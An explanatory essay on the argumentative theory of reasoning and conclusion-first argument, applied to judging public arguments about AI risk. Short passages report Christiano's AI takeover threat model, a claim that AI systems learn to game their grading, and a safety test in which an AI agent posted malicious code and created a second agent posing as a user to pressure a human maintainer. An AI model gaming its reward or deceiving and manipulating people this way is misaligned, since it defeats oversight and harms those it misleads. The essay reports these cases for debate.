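# The argumentative theory of reasoning and what it implies for judging AI risk arguments

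## What conclusion-first argument means and what is argued about AI risk

The argumentative theory of reasoning is a hypothesis in cognitive science about why humans reason. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade one another and judge one another's attempts at persuasion. If they are right, many arguments that seem to show how the author reached a conclusion are defences of one the author already held. This matters in disputes over artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers, executives and critics publish long arguments that advanced AI does or does not threaten humanity, and most people who read them have little other basis for judging the risk.

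### Intuitions, reasons and arguments

Suppose a woman looks at a used car and feels within a minute that she should not buy it. That feeling is an intuition, a belief she holds without being aware of any reasons for it. Mercier and Sperber trace intuitions to inference, an unconscious process that produces new beliefs from what a person already knows or perceives. People notice the resulting belief but not the steps that led to it.

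Her husband asks what is wrong with the car, and she answers that the seller dodged a question about its service history. Her answer is a reason, which is a premise offered in support of a conclusion. She could also give a full argument, which sets out the premises and conclusion together: sellers who dodge that question usually have something to hide, this seller dodged it, so the car is probably a bad buy.

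Mercier and Sperber warn against confusing inferences with arguments, though both have conclusions. An inference produces its conclusion, while an argument contains one, usually as its last part, so the order of steps on the page need not match the order in which the author thought of them. Their example is Descartes's "I think, therefore I am." Nearly everyone believed in their own existence before encountering this argument, and few people's belief depends on it, but someone looking for a reason to believe it will probably find the argument convincing.

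According to Mercier and Sperber, accepting an argument also depends on intuition, because the reader must intuitively find the step from premises to conclusion compelling. They also note that a person's conscious reason for a belief can be trust in the doctor, professor or priest who made the claim, rather than an argument about the subject matter.

### The test for a conclusion-first argument

A conclusion-first argument is one whose author held the conclusion before finding the reasons, and would probably have kept it had those reasons failed. Holding the conclusion first is not enough. If the woman happily buys the car once the seller produces a complete service record, her belief depended on her argument. But if she moves on to the colour of the exhaust smoke, and then to the neighbourhood, her belief didn't depend on the service record.

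The test comes from *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, by the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016). They ask whether a person without the stated justifications would have stayed about as confident, either by offering another justification or by no longer trying to justify the conclusion. Their example is Dana, who buys a newspaper and gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She tells herself that the seller is a fool, that he has sold her wet papers before, and that almost everyone keeps the extra money. If she lost any one of these excuses, she would look for another.

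Schwitzgebel and Ellis define rationalization more narrowly than conclusion-first argument. They mean a search for reasons under the influence of a distorting factor, something that makes a person favour a conclusion without being good evidence for it. In Dana's case, that factor is wanting the money. Their second test is whether the person would still have thought those reasons good enough without the preference, and Dana would not. She would have called it plainly wrong if she had watched a stranger pocket the difference.

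An argument can be conclusion-first without any distorting factor. The same paper gives the example of a reader who comes across a study by an Ice Cream Manufacturers' Advocacy Group reporting that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to life. The reader assumes that the study is poor, looks for the flaw, and settles on one (perhaps healthier people ended up in the ice-cream group) on fairly light evidence. If that flaw had turned out not to exist, the reader would have tried another. The objection is conclusion-first, but the reader is being sensible, because there were good grounds for suspicion before the search began. So the label describes the order in which an author arrived at the belief and the argument, and whether that order should count against the argument is a separate question.

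Schwitzgebel and Ellis call these tests diagnostic signs, neither necessary nor sufficient. A strongly motivated person may still give up a conclusion if they can't find a passable justification, and a habitual rationalizer sometimes finds reasons that would satisfy a careful judge. Dependence on a reason also comes in degrees, since losing the reason may lower someone's confidence only a little. And it is hard to establish whether the conclusion or the reasons came first when a person has thought about a question for years and met considerations on both sides, as anyone who has written about AI risk for a decade has.

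Conclusion-first argument is not lying, because the person making it believes the conclusion and, at least while making the case, thinks the reasons support it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis exclude deliberate lies from rationalization for the same reason.

Conclusion-first argument is also different from bias caused by payment. Money can make a person favour a conclusion, but so can reluctance to admit a wrong, loyalty to the home team, or having said the same thing yesterday, all of which Schwitzgebel and Ellis list. An unpaid author can argue conclusion-first, and a well-paid one may have followed the evidence to a view that happens to suit an employer. To test for the influence of pay, one would ask whether the author would still hold the belief without the salary, while the test for conclusion-first argument is whether the author would still hold it with the same salary but without the reasons.

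A sound intuition that someone explains later can look like a conclusion-first argument. An engineer might glance at a drawing, feel that a beam will sag, and then do the calculation that shows why. If she would have dropped the worry had the calculation shown that the beam would hold, the calculation was a real check and her argument is not conclusion-first. Otherwise it is conclusion-first, though she may still be right about the beam.

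An early example from the AI debate shows how hard it is to apply the test to other people. In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky described people who dismissed his ideas about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by saying he had no PhD. He had not met this objection when he wrote about human rationality, and he expected that if he had a PhD, the critics would ask for tenure at a major university instead. He also cited Eric Drexler, who spent six years working out the technical details of molecular nanotechnology and earned a doctorate for it. As far as Yudkowsky had heard, the critics who had demanded these things did not change their minds.

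One side of the dispute tells this anecdote about the other, and the other side could easily tell a similar one. Someone warns that AI will seize power through cyberattacks, hears that the systems are secure, and moves on to engineered viruses with no loss of confidence. Yudkowsky himself acknowledged that the real reasons for a disagreement are often respectable but hard to convey, such as specialist knowledge, a long chain of background, or patterns learned from experience. He also listed fear of having been wrong and self-deception among the possible reasons.

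### What is argued about AI risk

The central warning is that advanced AI could escape human control, with catastrophic results. Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave this warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is a high risk of "AI takeover" within three years, in which AI systems pursuing goals would run things and people could not stop them. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and his host, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, also raised a worry about training. They argued that developers reward systems for high scores, which is different from teaching them to help, and that the systems are learning to game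 the grading.

The best-known reply is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they expect its transformative effects to take decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defends the framework, barring a discontinuity such as AI that improves itself. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) doubts the speed and scale that the alarmed camp predicts but grants that it is right about the direction.

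Other critics reject the terms of the discussion. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the phrase "artificial intelligence" names no coherent set of technologies and has been a marketing term since 1956. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) objects to technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to make it safe. This objection concerns where a claim comes from. Some insiders expect upheaval and stress the benefits. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund audience that humanity can share in those benefits if it uses foresight and restraint (*Import AI 477*, 2026).

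### Why these arguments are hard to judge

Christiano took three evenings to deliver his argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is 15,000 words long and is becoming a book. They describe it as stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and say that responding to counterarguments point by point would have made it several times longer.

The length of an argument matters because a leaning towards one answer can affect how a reader judges every step. Suppose a conclusion needs six steps, each of which must hold given the ones before it. A reader who gives every step a probability of 0.9 arrives at 0.9⁶, or about 53%, while a reader who gives every step 0.7 arrives at about 12%. Neither 0.9 nor 0.7 looks unreasonable for any single step, yet only the first reader ends up thinking the conclusion more likely than not. Schwitzgebel and Ellis see the same weakness in philosophy, where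 many lines of thought depend on judgements of plausibility that can be biased by a wish for the conclusion. Reassuring arguments are just as vulnerable, since the case that people will stay in control also depends on a chain of steps.

No AI has taken over a country, and no society has lived alongside machines more capable than its members, so authors reason from comparisons. Their choice of comparison determines much of their answer. Hinton compares humans overseeing AI to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult, though the gap in intelligence could be much wider. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) presented the choice as one between an "alien mind" and something more normal.

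Forecasting records help with some of this. Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven forecasting record, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so in July 2025. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in 2021 of AI progress up to 2026, and it has held up well. These successes favour the people who expected fast progress in what AI can do, but takeover also depends on how institutions respond. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call Kokotajlo's technical predictions eerily accurate but say that his predictions about social impact were, overall, not even right in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded.

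Finally, most readers cannot check the steps of AI risk arguments for themselves. By contrast, anyone can check the answer to a well-known puzzle in *Reasoning and Argumentation* (Mercier, 2025), in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball may seem to cost 10 cents, but adding the prices shows that it costs 5 cents. No similar calculation can check a claim about what a future AI system will pursue after training, so readers have to trust an expert, and the experts disagree.

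The rival camps disagree even about the present. Christiano told his audience about a safety test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code, then created a second agent that posed as a user and pressed the human maintainer to accept it. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan says he thinks the people predicting doom are mistaken and sees limits to what the rogue-agent incidents showed. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the camps differ over things anyone could in principle observe now, such as how fast AI is spreading, and that they lack ways to settle whether their predictions are right. Each worldview can seem almost true by definition to the people who hold it.

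### How common it is, and where argument corrects it

Someone who cannot check an argument may reasonably ask how it came about. The answer depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all public AI risk arguments that are conclusion-first, regardless of author. A survey cannot measure this share directly. Schwitzgebel and Ellis say that there is no straightforward way to measure how common rationalization is in everyday life, and that scholars can reasonably disagree about it. They also observe that rationalizing is easier to see in people whose conclusions one rejects, and that quickly accusing them of it can itself be a rationalization for ignoring them. Any estimate therefore has to judge warnings and reassurances by the same standard.

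Argument between people can also correct the one-sidedness of each, but only under some conditions. Mercier distinguishes reasoning, the private weighing of reasons, from argumentation, in which at least two people take turns producing and evaluating them. By his summary of the evidence, discussion improves a group's performance when its members have common incentives but disagree about something. The AI risk debate has plenty of disagreement, but common incentives are harder to find, and much of the exchange takes place in essays written months apart. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer one critic, Scott Alexander, point by point, because they thought he had mostly talked past them and that they would probably do the same to him. They had found moderated conversations more useful, and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year.

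## What the argumentative theory claims and what its critics answer

Mercier and Sperber hypothesize that the main function of reasoning is argument. They use "function" as biologists do, to mean an effect of a trait that helps explain why the trait evolved and persisted. A trait can have several functions. The human foot, in their example, serves for both running and walking, but it is better built for walking, so walking is its main function. Similarly, they allow that reasoning may help people in various ways and claim only that it suits argument best.

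### Why speakers need reasons

Communication lasts only if it benefits both sides, since otherwise people would stop talking or stop listening. A listener gains when the message is true, or close enough, while a speaker gains when it has the desired effect on the listener. A false message can sometimes have that effect as well as a true one. A few messages, such as "I am not mute", are true whenever someone says them aloud, but most could be false.

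Listeners use epistemic vigilance, a set of checks on speakers and messages, to avoid being misled. Mercier and Sperber single out two of these checks. Listeners judge how competent and well-meaning the speaker is, which children start doing at about age three. They also compare the message with what they already believe. If the message conflicts with a belief, they can reject the message, revise the belief, or revise their trust in the speaker.

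These checks can also block true messages. Suppose a stranger tells some walkers that the footbridge ahead has collapsed. They don't know the stranger, and they crossed the bridge last week, so they may well walk on. The stranger can't earn their trust in half a minute but can point to planks floating down the river, painted the same green as the bridge. The walkers can see the planks for themselves, and now find it harder to keep believing the bridge is intact than to accept the message. The stranger has given them an argument, made of premises they accept and arranged so that rejecting the conclusion would fit badly with their other beliefs.

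On this account, people evolved the ability to reason because exchanging arguments benefited them. Listeners who checked for coherence gave speakers a reason to show that their claims were coherent, and once speakers did so, listeners who could tell a good argument from a bad one had an advantage. Speakers can still offer a bad argument and hope nobody notices, but listeners can inspect an argument in a way they can't inspect a plain request for trust. Mercier and Sperber concede that archaeology can hardly show whether early humans argued much, though anthropologists have repeatedly observed people arguing in small traditional societies.

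### Intuitions about reasons

Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, to mean constructing or assessing an argument that is at least partly explicit. Picturing tomorrow's meeting or choosing a route home does not count unless the person considers reasons for a conclusion.

Even in this narrow sense, reasoning depends on intuition, because people must sense that a premise supports a conclusion. Mercier and Sperber attribute this ability to a specialised mental mechanism, similar to those people use to understand what others want or what a speaker means. The walkers see at once that green planks are a bad sign for a green bridge. Someone could state a rule connecting the two, but the walkers would then have to sense that the rule applied here, and a further rule would raise the same problem. At some point a person has to accept a step without another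 argument for it.

The deliberate part is joining several such steps into a longer argument and presenting it. Because the steps can be about anything, a mechanism that deals only with reasons can look like an all-purpose intelligence.

The conclusion of a long argument therefore still depends on its author's intuitions, but setting out the argument lets people with other intuitions examine each step.

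### What the theory predicts, and what would refute it

Mercier and Sperber derive several predictions about how people reason today:

- People who produce arguments should look mostly for reasons on their own side, because a speaker who wants to convince someone has little use for reasons against. This is myside bias.
- People should be more demanding and more objective when they assess other people's arguments, provided that they want the truth and have no position to defend.
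- People should reason better in discussion with those who disagree than they do alone.
- People who reason about a choice should drift towards the option that is easiest to defend, even if it is not the best one.

An experiment by the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee illustrates the last of these. Participants could choose between a two-ounce chocolate worth $2, shaped like a cockroach, and a half-ounce chocolate worth 50 cents, shaped like a heart. Most (68%) chose the cockroach, although more than half thought they would enjoy the heart more. Mercier and Sperber think this happened because size and price are easy to cite as reasons, while disgust at a shape seems a silly one. They call the choice clearly wrong. In a 2011 commentary on the theory, *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*, Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran point out that someone facing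 a similar choice in the environment where humans evolved would have done well to take the larger piece of food.

A more telling test is to vary whether people expect to justify themselves. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb, who also commented on the 2011 article, had studied choices between two options plus a decoy, a third option clearly worse than one of the two. Adding the decoy tends to make the option that beats it more popular, since people then have a ready reason to choose that option. This effect grew when participants had to justify their choice to others, and disappeared when the experimenters prompted them to think about regret instead. The theory predicts the first result, but the second suggests that people can also reason towards a choice that satisfies their own standards.

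Mercier and Sperber say that the argumentative theory would fail if experiments did not find these patterns, and even more clearly if the main features of reasoning matched some other function. The theory would be untenable if people were simply bad at arguing. It would count against the theory if people could easily set their own side's interests aside. The discovery of a culture whose members could not reason, or would not argue, would refute it.

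One of these conditions is not entirely clear, because the authors predict that true myside bias will appear only in argumentative situations but also say that finding it only in argumentative settings would be evidence against the theory. The two statements are consistent if a person thinking alone is often preparing for a future argument, as the authors believe. But almost any private reasoning could be preparation of that kind, which makes this prediction hard to falsify. The authors also acknowledge that other theories yield most of the same predictions, but they claim that theirs explains why people have these tendencies.

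### Two rival accounts

The best-known alternative, dual-process theory, divides the mind into System 1, fast and unconscious processes that are broadly reliable but make systematic mistakes, and System 2, slow and conscious reasoning that evolved to correct them. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, System 1 produces the tempting but wrong answer of 10 cents, and people who make the effort use System 2 to reach the correct answer of 5 cents.

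Mercier and Sperber object that people also make new mistakes when they reason, and that they tend to defend their intuitive answers when they reason about them. In his 2025 encyclopedia article, Mercier criticises dual-process models for treating reasoning as a "silver bullet" that outperforms System 1 at every task. He places reasoning inside System 1, as one more specialised mechanism. Dual-process theory therefore implies that further thought should help someone who is left alone with a wrong answer, whereas the argumentative theory implies that the person will mostly find a better defence of it and that the correction will usually come from somebody else.

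The evidence is mixed. The psychologist Wim De Neys, another of the 2011 commentators, pointed out that people take longer over problems in which a familiar belief conflicts with logic, though they often get them wrong. They seem to notice the conflict even when they have nobody to argue with. Mercier and Sperber replied that participants told to be logical will naturally try, and that the interesting fact is how many fail at tasks that require little computation.

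In *Review of Mercier and Sperber's The Enigma of Reason*, Mascarenhas (2019) argues that much of the research called reasoning research is about the immediate pull of an answer like "10 cents", which people feel before they have thought of any reasons. A theory about reasons does not replace a theory of that pull. In *Replies to Critics* (2019), Mercier and Sperber agreed that their thesis covers only reasoning as they define it, and said their target was the supposed function of System 2.

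Social psychologist Jonathan Haidt's 2001 social intuitionist model is much closer to Mercier and Sperber's view. He proposed that people usually reach moral judgements by quick intuition and reason afterwards, largely to justify those judgements to others. His best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a moral judgement even though they cannot give a reason for it. Mercier and Sperber describe his account as very similar to theirs for the special case of morality, but they apply the idea to reasoning on every subject, including matters of fact.

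Some moral psychologists, including Haidt, think that moral arguments rarely move people and that stories and emotional appeals work better. Mercier and Sperber expect people to be somewhat receptive to moral arguments while judging them by their own moral intuitions. Their evolutionary account requires some receptiveness, because speakers would gain nothing by giving reasons to listeners who never responded to good ones.

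### Justifying oneself: the 2017 book

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber gave reasoning a second function. In Mascarenhas's summary, people produce reasons to justify themselves as well as arguments to convince others. For example, a manager who turns down a job applicant might tell her colleagues that there were gaps in the applicant's work history. In the book's terms, she is protecting her reputation and letting her colleagues know what to expect of her and what she expects of them.

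The gaps may not have caused her decision. Dogramaci's *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (2020) quotes Mercier and Sperber as writing that people choose the reasons they attribute to themselves less for psychological accuracy than for their value as justifications. On this view, post hoc justification is one of the functions of reasoning, whereas a dual-process theorist would treat it as a failure of reasoning.

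The philosopher Dogramaci cannot see what evolutionary benefit this would bring. If the reasons people give are often not their real ones, he doesn't see how hearing them helps anyone decide whom to trust. He thinks that saying people reason to manage their reputations is like saying they sleep in order to rest. One possible answer is that giving a reason commits a person to it. The manager's colleagues can hold her to her rule about gaps when the next applicant arrives, even if her real objection to the first was his manner. Mercier and Sperber mention commitments, but they give the reputational function only three and a half pages and do not show there that people keep to the reasons they have given.

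In a 2025 article, Mercier calls the wider version the interactionist theory of reason. It is a stronger claim than the 2011 original, in which argument was the main function of reasoning but possibly not the only one. In the 2025 version, people find and evaluate reasons well in a social setting, quickly and with little effort, but reason quite poorly when they attempt anything else. On this view, someone reasoning alone is mostly finding arguments for an existing belief or estimating which choice would be easiest to defend.

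### Does reasoning also serve individual thought?

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the 2011 article with 24 commentaries and a reply. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts much of the theory. He agrees that people often construct arguments for answers they reached by intuition, and that reasoning may have evolved for argument. But a trait that evolved for one purpose can take on another, which biologists call exaptation. Evans believes people came to use reasoning for reflection and for thinking through consequences. For example, politicians have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, presumably because they foresaw the result. Climate policy also depends on detailed hypothetical thinking about the planet's future.

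Mercier and Sperber allow that solitary reasoning may have been useful enough to count as a further function. They doubt that it helps much in anticipating the future, which they attribute more to imagination and simulation, and they maintain that the typical failures of reasoning make most sense if its main function is argument. Part of the disagreement is over what "reasoning" means, since Evans includes several abilities that they leave out.

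Evans also cites evidence that people working on a logic puzzle sometimes hold back their intuitive answer when they can't find a justification for it. Mercier and Sperber themselves say that someone who looks for arguments and finds none may retreat to a weaker position that is easier to defend. In both cases the search began from a conclusion, but failing to find reasons changed what the person was willing to say. So even if the theory is entirely right, a one-sided search for reasons is not enough to make an argument conclusion-first.

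### What does the speaker gain?

Dogramaci mainly objects to the evolutionary explanation of myside bias. The bias leads people to defend what they already believe, and he sees no general advantage in persuading others to share those beliefs. It would clearly be useful to make others believe whatever suits you, but that may not be what you believe yourself. A forager who persuades the neighbours that a valley is full of berries may get help picking them, or may lose them to the neighbours.

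He argues that if speaker and listener have the same evidence, the speaker is as likely as the listener to have misjudged it, so winning the listener over brings no benefit on average. If the speaker knows she has better evidence, she can simply share it. If she has better evidence without realising it, a habit of pushing her own view will also lead her to push it when her evidence is worse.

Mercier read a draft and replied that it is best for both people to start by assuming they are right, and then let the listeners' objective evaluation sort the true beliefs from the false. *The Enigma of Reason* has an example of how this could save effort. Two engineers, Ella and Dick, must agree on whether to build a suspension bridge or a cantilever bridge. Each could research the pros and cons of both designs. Or Ella could argue for the suspension bridge and Dick for the cantilever, and then they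 could debate. That way, each would have to find only half as many arguments.

Dogramaci grants that this may have some merit for bridges. But he says the considerations behind most everyday choices are not hard to find, and that when people miss them, myside bias is usually the reason. He also doesn't see why two people who disagree would reach the truth faster by sticking to their views than by yielding.

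The cognitive scientist Jean-Louis Dessalles had raised a related difficulty in 2011, that better shared knowledge is good for the group but natural selection does not operate at that level. He suggested that people argue to advertise their skill at catching lies and errors. Mercier and Sperber answered that their theory is about benefits to individuals. They also said that arguers usually offer the first passable argument that comes to mind and try another only if it fails, which would be a poor way to advertise skill. They added that speakers argue for whatever they would benefit from others believing. That would explain why a lawyer argues for a client, but not why people are so partial to their own sincere opinions, so Dogramaci's question remains largely unanswered.

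### Are people good at arguing?

The theory depends on people being competent at producing and evaluating arguments without special training. Maralee Harrell, a philosopher who commented on Mercier and Sperber's article, thinks the research doesn't support this claim because it defines these skills too loosely. An argument has content (its statements) and structure (how the premises support the conclusion). Some studies test only one of these. Others count merely listing reasons as producing an argument. In Harrell's own research, untrained college students could find the conclusion of a simple argument but, without prompting, were poor at identifying the premises and how they supported it. These skills improve with specific training.

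Another commentator, the psychologist Christopher Wolfe, cited experiments in which only about 35% of college students could identify the main claims and reasons in written arguments. James Uleman and colleagues pointed out that the classic evidence that strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones is circular, because the original researchers had chosen the "strong" arguments by testing in advance which ones people found strong.

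Mercier and Sperber say that a skilled arguer may be unable to diagram an argument, just as a fluent speaker may be unable to say what a verb is. They also count analyzing long texts as an extra skill, useful in academic life but not part of the basic ability to argue. Among the pretested arguments, a strong one said that graduates of universities with a certain exam earned higher starting salaries, and a clearly weaker one said that going without the exam violated a tradition dating back to the ancient Greeks.

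The comparison with language is a reasonable defence of the evolutionary claim, which requires only that people can argue face to face about what to do next. It is less reassuring for people reading about AI risk, because many of those arguments are long essays. Following the structure of a long written argument is the kind of skill that Harrell and Wolfe find lacking, and Mercier and Sperber do not claim that people have it by nature.

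### Why would a tool for persuasion change minds?

Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran ask why people give way to each other's arguments if they reason in order to persuade. In a discussion, skilled persuaders should only get better at defending what they already believed. Yet groups are often good at finding the truth, as Mercier and Sperber themselves stress. The two philosophers outline an alternative based on the work of the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, in which reasoning might be a conversation that people have learned to hold in their own heads, and its function might be to work out what to think. They grant that this view does not explain myside bias as well as the argumentative theory does.

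Mercier and Sperber reply that persuasion is only half of the theory. Speakers reason to persuade, listeners reason to avoid being fooled, and the same person does both in turn. In their view, reasoning evolved partly to make people change their minds when given good reasons. They accept that the original article said more about speakers than about listeners, which they attribute to the research available. They also argue that the Vygotskian idea supports their theory. Computer scientists do not normally write reasoning programs as dialogues between two parties, so if human thought has that form, it is probably because reasoning evolved for dialogue.

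This answers the objection, but only for listeners who have no stake in the outcome. Mercier and Sperber say that people with an opinion to defend don't really evaluate the other side's arguments, but set out from the start to rebut them. In a public dispute, then, fair evaluation should come mainly from the audience. Some later evidence suggests that an audience can judge an argument apart from its source. In *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber report a preliminary finding that participants evaluated equally strong arguments alike whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted. They add that evaluating an argument differs from openly agreeing with it. An employee may endorse a boss's terrible reason, and a party member may reject a criticism that privately seems right.

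### The evolutionary claim and the behaviour

According to the argumentative theory, reasoning evolved and persisted mainly because it helped people exchange arguments. The theory also holds that people today produce reasons mostly for their own side, that they judge other people's reasons more strictly than their own, and that discussion with someone who disagrees can correct them.

The theory's description of how people reason could be accurate even if its evolutionary claim is wrong. Dogramaci rejects the theory's explanation of myside bias but calls the bias one of the most widely documented findings in cognitive psychology. Evans disputes how far reasoning is limited to argument, but agrees that people often construct arguments for answers they already had. Myside bias may instead be a by-product of how memory works, or a habit that people learn, but an author who has it will write the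 same one-sided essay whatever its cause.

Proving the evolutionary claim would also not show how often any particular group of authors argues from a fixed conclusion. For example, Mercier and Sperber deny that reasoning evolved to signal loyalty to a group, because people can do that just as well with a badge or a bare statement of opinion. But they accept that signaling loyalty can be someone's main goal in giving a reason. A motive outside their evolutionary account may therefore explain much of what people write about AI.

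For a reader deciding how much weight to give a warning or a reassurance about AI, the only useful questions are about people's behaviour: how strongly they favour their own side when they look for reasons, and how often they keep a conclusion after those reasons fail. Experiments on living people can address both, whatever early humans used reasoning for.

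## How people produce reasons for a view they already hold

Suppose a shop sells apples, among other things, and none of the apples are organic. A customer may feel at once that none of the shop's fruit is organic. If a friend asks her why, she says that apples are fruit and that none of the apples are organic. Both statements are true and relevant, so she looks no further. But the shop may also stock organic pears, so it follows only that some of the fruit is not organic.

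Mercier argues in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016) that when people produce arguments, they usually start with an intuitive answer, look for reasons in its favour, and stop at the first ones that seem adequate. The search is one-sided, which is myside bias, and the checking is light, which he calls laziness. Myside bias also affects what people choose to read. In one experiment he describes, participants guessed which of two paintings other people would prefer, then tended to choose reviews whose titles suggested they would favour that painting.

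Mercier thinks people save effort in conversation by checking their own reasons only lightly. In his example, Martin wants to rent an apartment in Brooklyn and tells Sarah, who prefers one in Soho, that his commute would be shorter. She could answer that hers would be longer, that it would take her through unpleasant streets, or that she has had the longer commute for years. Martin could prepare for all of these objections, but it is easier to wait and see which one she raises. This works only if the conversation continues. If they were arguing by text message and Martin could not get to his phone, Sarah's unanswered objections might leave her more convinced than before.

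Sometimes people are drawn to two options rather than a single favoured answer. According to query theory, an account of decision-making that Mercier draws on, they then look for reasons for each option in turn, and the first search interferes with the second. When experimenters switched the order in which people considered the options, people's answers reversed.

Researchers can measure how firmly people hold to a first answer by the retention rate, the share who keep it after being asked for reasons. A high rate does not prove that the reasons made no difference, because people whose first answer was right should keep it. Researchers can learn more by comparing how often people abandon wrong answers with how often they abandon right ones.

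### Early evidence

Jonathan Evans, who later defended solitary reasoning against Mercier and Sperber, ran one of the first experiments on how people justify answers they already have, with Peter Wason. In *Rationalization in a reasoning task* (1976), they gave separate groups different solutions to the same problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked for a justification. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they had received, and were generally very confident in them. Evans and Wason concluded that people explaining their own reasoning are mostly rationalizing and have little insight into how they reached the answer.

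An experimenter had vouched for the answer, so the participants could sensibly assume that a good reason for it existed. The result shows how easily people find reasons for a wrong answer, but it does not show that they would have kept the answer if the reasons had failed.

In *Learning to reason*, Perkins (2019) summarises a study he published in 1985, in which people wrote about public issues and chose their own side. Participants ranged from first-year high school students to fourth-year graduate students, and also included adults who had left education years before. Perkins picked issues on which common knowledge offers plenty to say on both sides, and he avoided the word "argument" because it might make people defensive. Even so, participants wrote little and mostly neglected the other side. Each year of education added only about a tenth of a line of argument.

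In a follow-up, Perkins asked 20 high school students for a snap judgement on an issue, then gave them 15 minutes to list their thoughts. He told them that the aim was to show good thinking and that they did not have to persuade anyone. On average, they produced 3.5 arguments for their own side and 0.7 for the other. An interviewer then pressed them for more with general prompts that gave no hints about the issue. They came up with another 3.8 arguments for their own side and 4.9 for the other, so they had been able to find opposing arguments all along. The prompting also produced an average of 1.55 of the two arguments that each student chose as the strongest against their own position.

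Yet only three of the 20 students reversed their position. Of the other 17, five changed their level of confidence, and four of those became more confident. The sample is small, and keeping a position after hearing the other side can be reasonable if one's own side still looks stronger. But the students had made a snap judgement on a subject they estimated they had thought about for half an hour on average, so one might have expected five new opposing arguments to sway more of them.

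Perkins also recruited 39 adults who were struggling with a major personal decision, such as one about a job or a marriage. Their arguments about that decision were almost balanced, averaging 4.7 for the option they leaned towards and 4.0 against it. The same people averaged 2.5 arguments for their own side and 1.4 against it when asked whether to freeze nuclear weapons. Perkins warns that this does not show people are fairer about their own lives in general, since he had chosen people who were having trouble deciding. The result does suggest that one-sidedness depends on having already made up one's mind.

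For *The Skills of Argument* (1991), Deanna Kuhn asked 160 people aged 14 to 69 why released prisoners return to crime, why children fail at school and what causes unemployment. Baron (1992) reviews the results in *The Skills of Argument by Deanna Kuhn*. Nearly everyone had a theory, but many could not offer what Kuhn called genuine evidence, which is distinct from the causal story and bears on whether that story is true. Someone who blames reoffending on bad neighbourhoods could point out, say, that prisoners who settle elsewhere reoffend less. Many people instead gave "pseudoevidence", such as a story about a man who went back to his old street and his old friends. Most thought they had proved their theory, and their confidence was unrelated to the quality of their evidence.

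Kuhn then showed people evidence designed to be useless, including an account of one individual that mentioned no causes. They tended to interpret it as supporting their theory. Some implied that no counterargument could affect their belief, which comes close to admitting that the belief did not depend on reasons.

Baron admires the book but has reservations. He objects that the interviewers pushed people to take a position and then treated it as theirs, although most had already thought about the questions and held clear views. Some of the poor answers may have been good answers to a question people had misunderstood. He also thinks describing a mechanism can be real evidence. For instance, the claim that electromagnetic fields cause cancer is more believable if living tissue contains particles that respond to magnets. If Kuhn scored some sound mechanisms as pseudoevidence, people's evidence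 was better than she reported, and their confidence may have matched its quality more closely than it appears from her figures.

### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) start from Perkins's remark that many people's arguments make only "superficial sense". They tested whether people would accept those same arguments from somebody else by having participants judge their own arguments without realizing it.

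In their first experiment, 237 people in the United States worked through five short logic problems online. Each was a syllogism with an unstated premise. In the apple problem, for example, that premise is that apples are fruit. Participants chose one of five answers and explained their choice. Immediately afterwards, they saw each problem again with a reminder of their answer. They also saw a different answer and an argument for it, both supposedly from another participant, and could change their own answer.

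On four of the problems, the reminder was accurate and the researchers had written the other person's argument. On the other problem, they switched the two answers. If the customer in the apple example had taken part, she might have read that she had chosen "some of the fruit is not organic". She would then have seen her real answer, that none of the fruit is organic, and her own explanation below it, both presented as a stranger's. The method adapts choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their recorded answer.

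At the end, the researchers described the switch and asked whether participants had noticed it. About 53% said yes, though only 32% of those could identify which problem it affected. Trouche and colleagues excluded everyone who said yes, to make sure the remaining 108 people had taken their own argument for someone else's. Of these people, 56% rejected that argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for invalid answers and 41% of their arguments for valid ones. The share with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%.

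This left open how critical people had been when they first wrote the arguments. Those who were right might have relied on intuition, with reasoning adding nothing. So in a second experiment, with 174 participants, the researchers asked first for a fast, intuitive answer and then for an argument. Participants could change their answer as they wrote the argument. The switch came last, as before.

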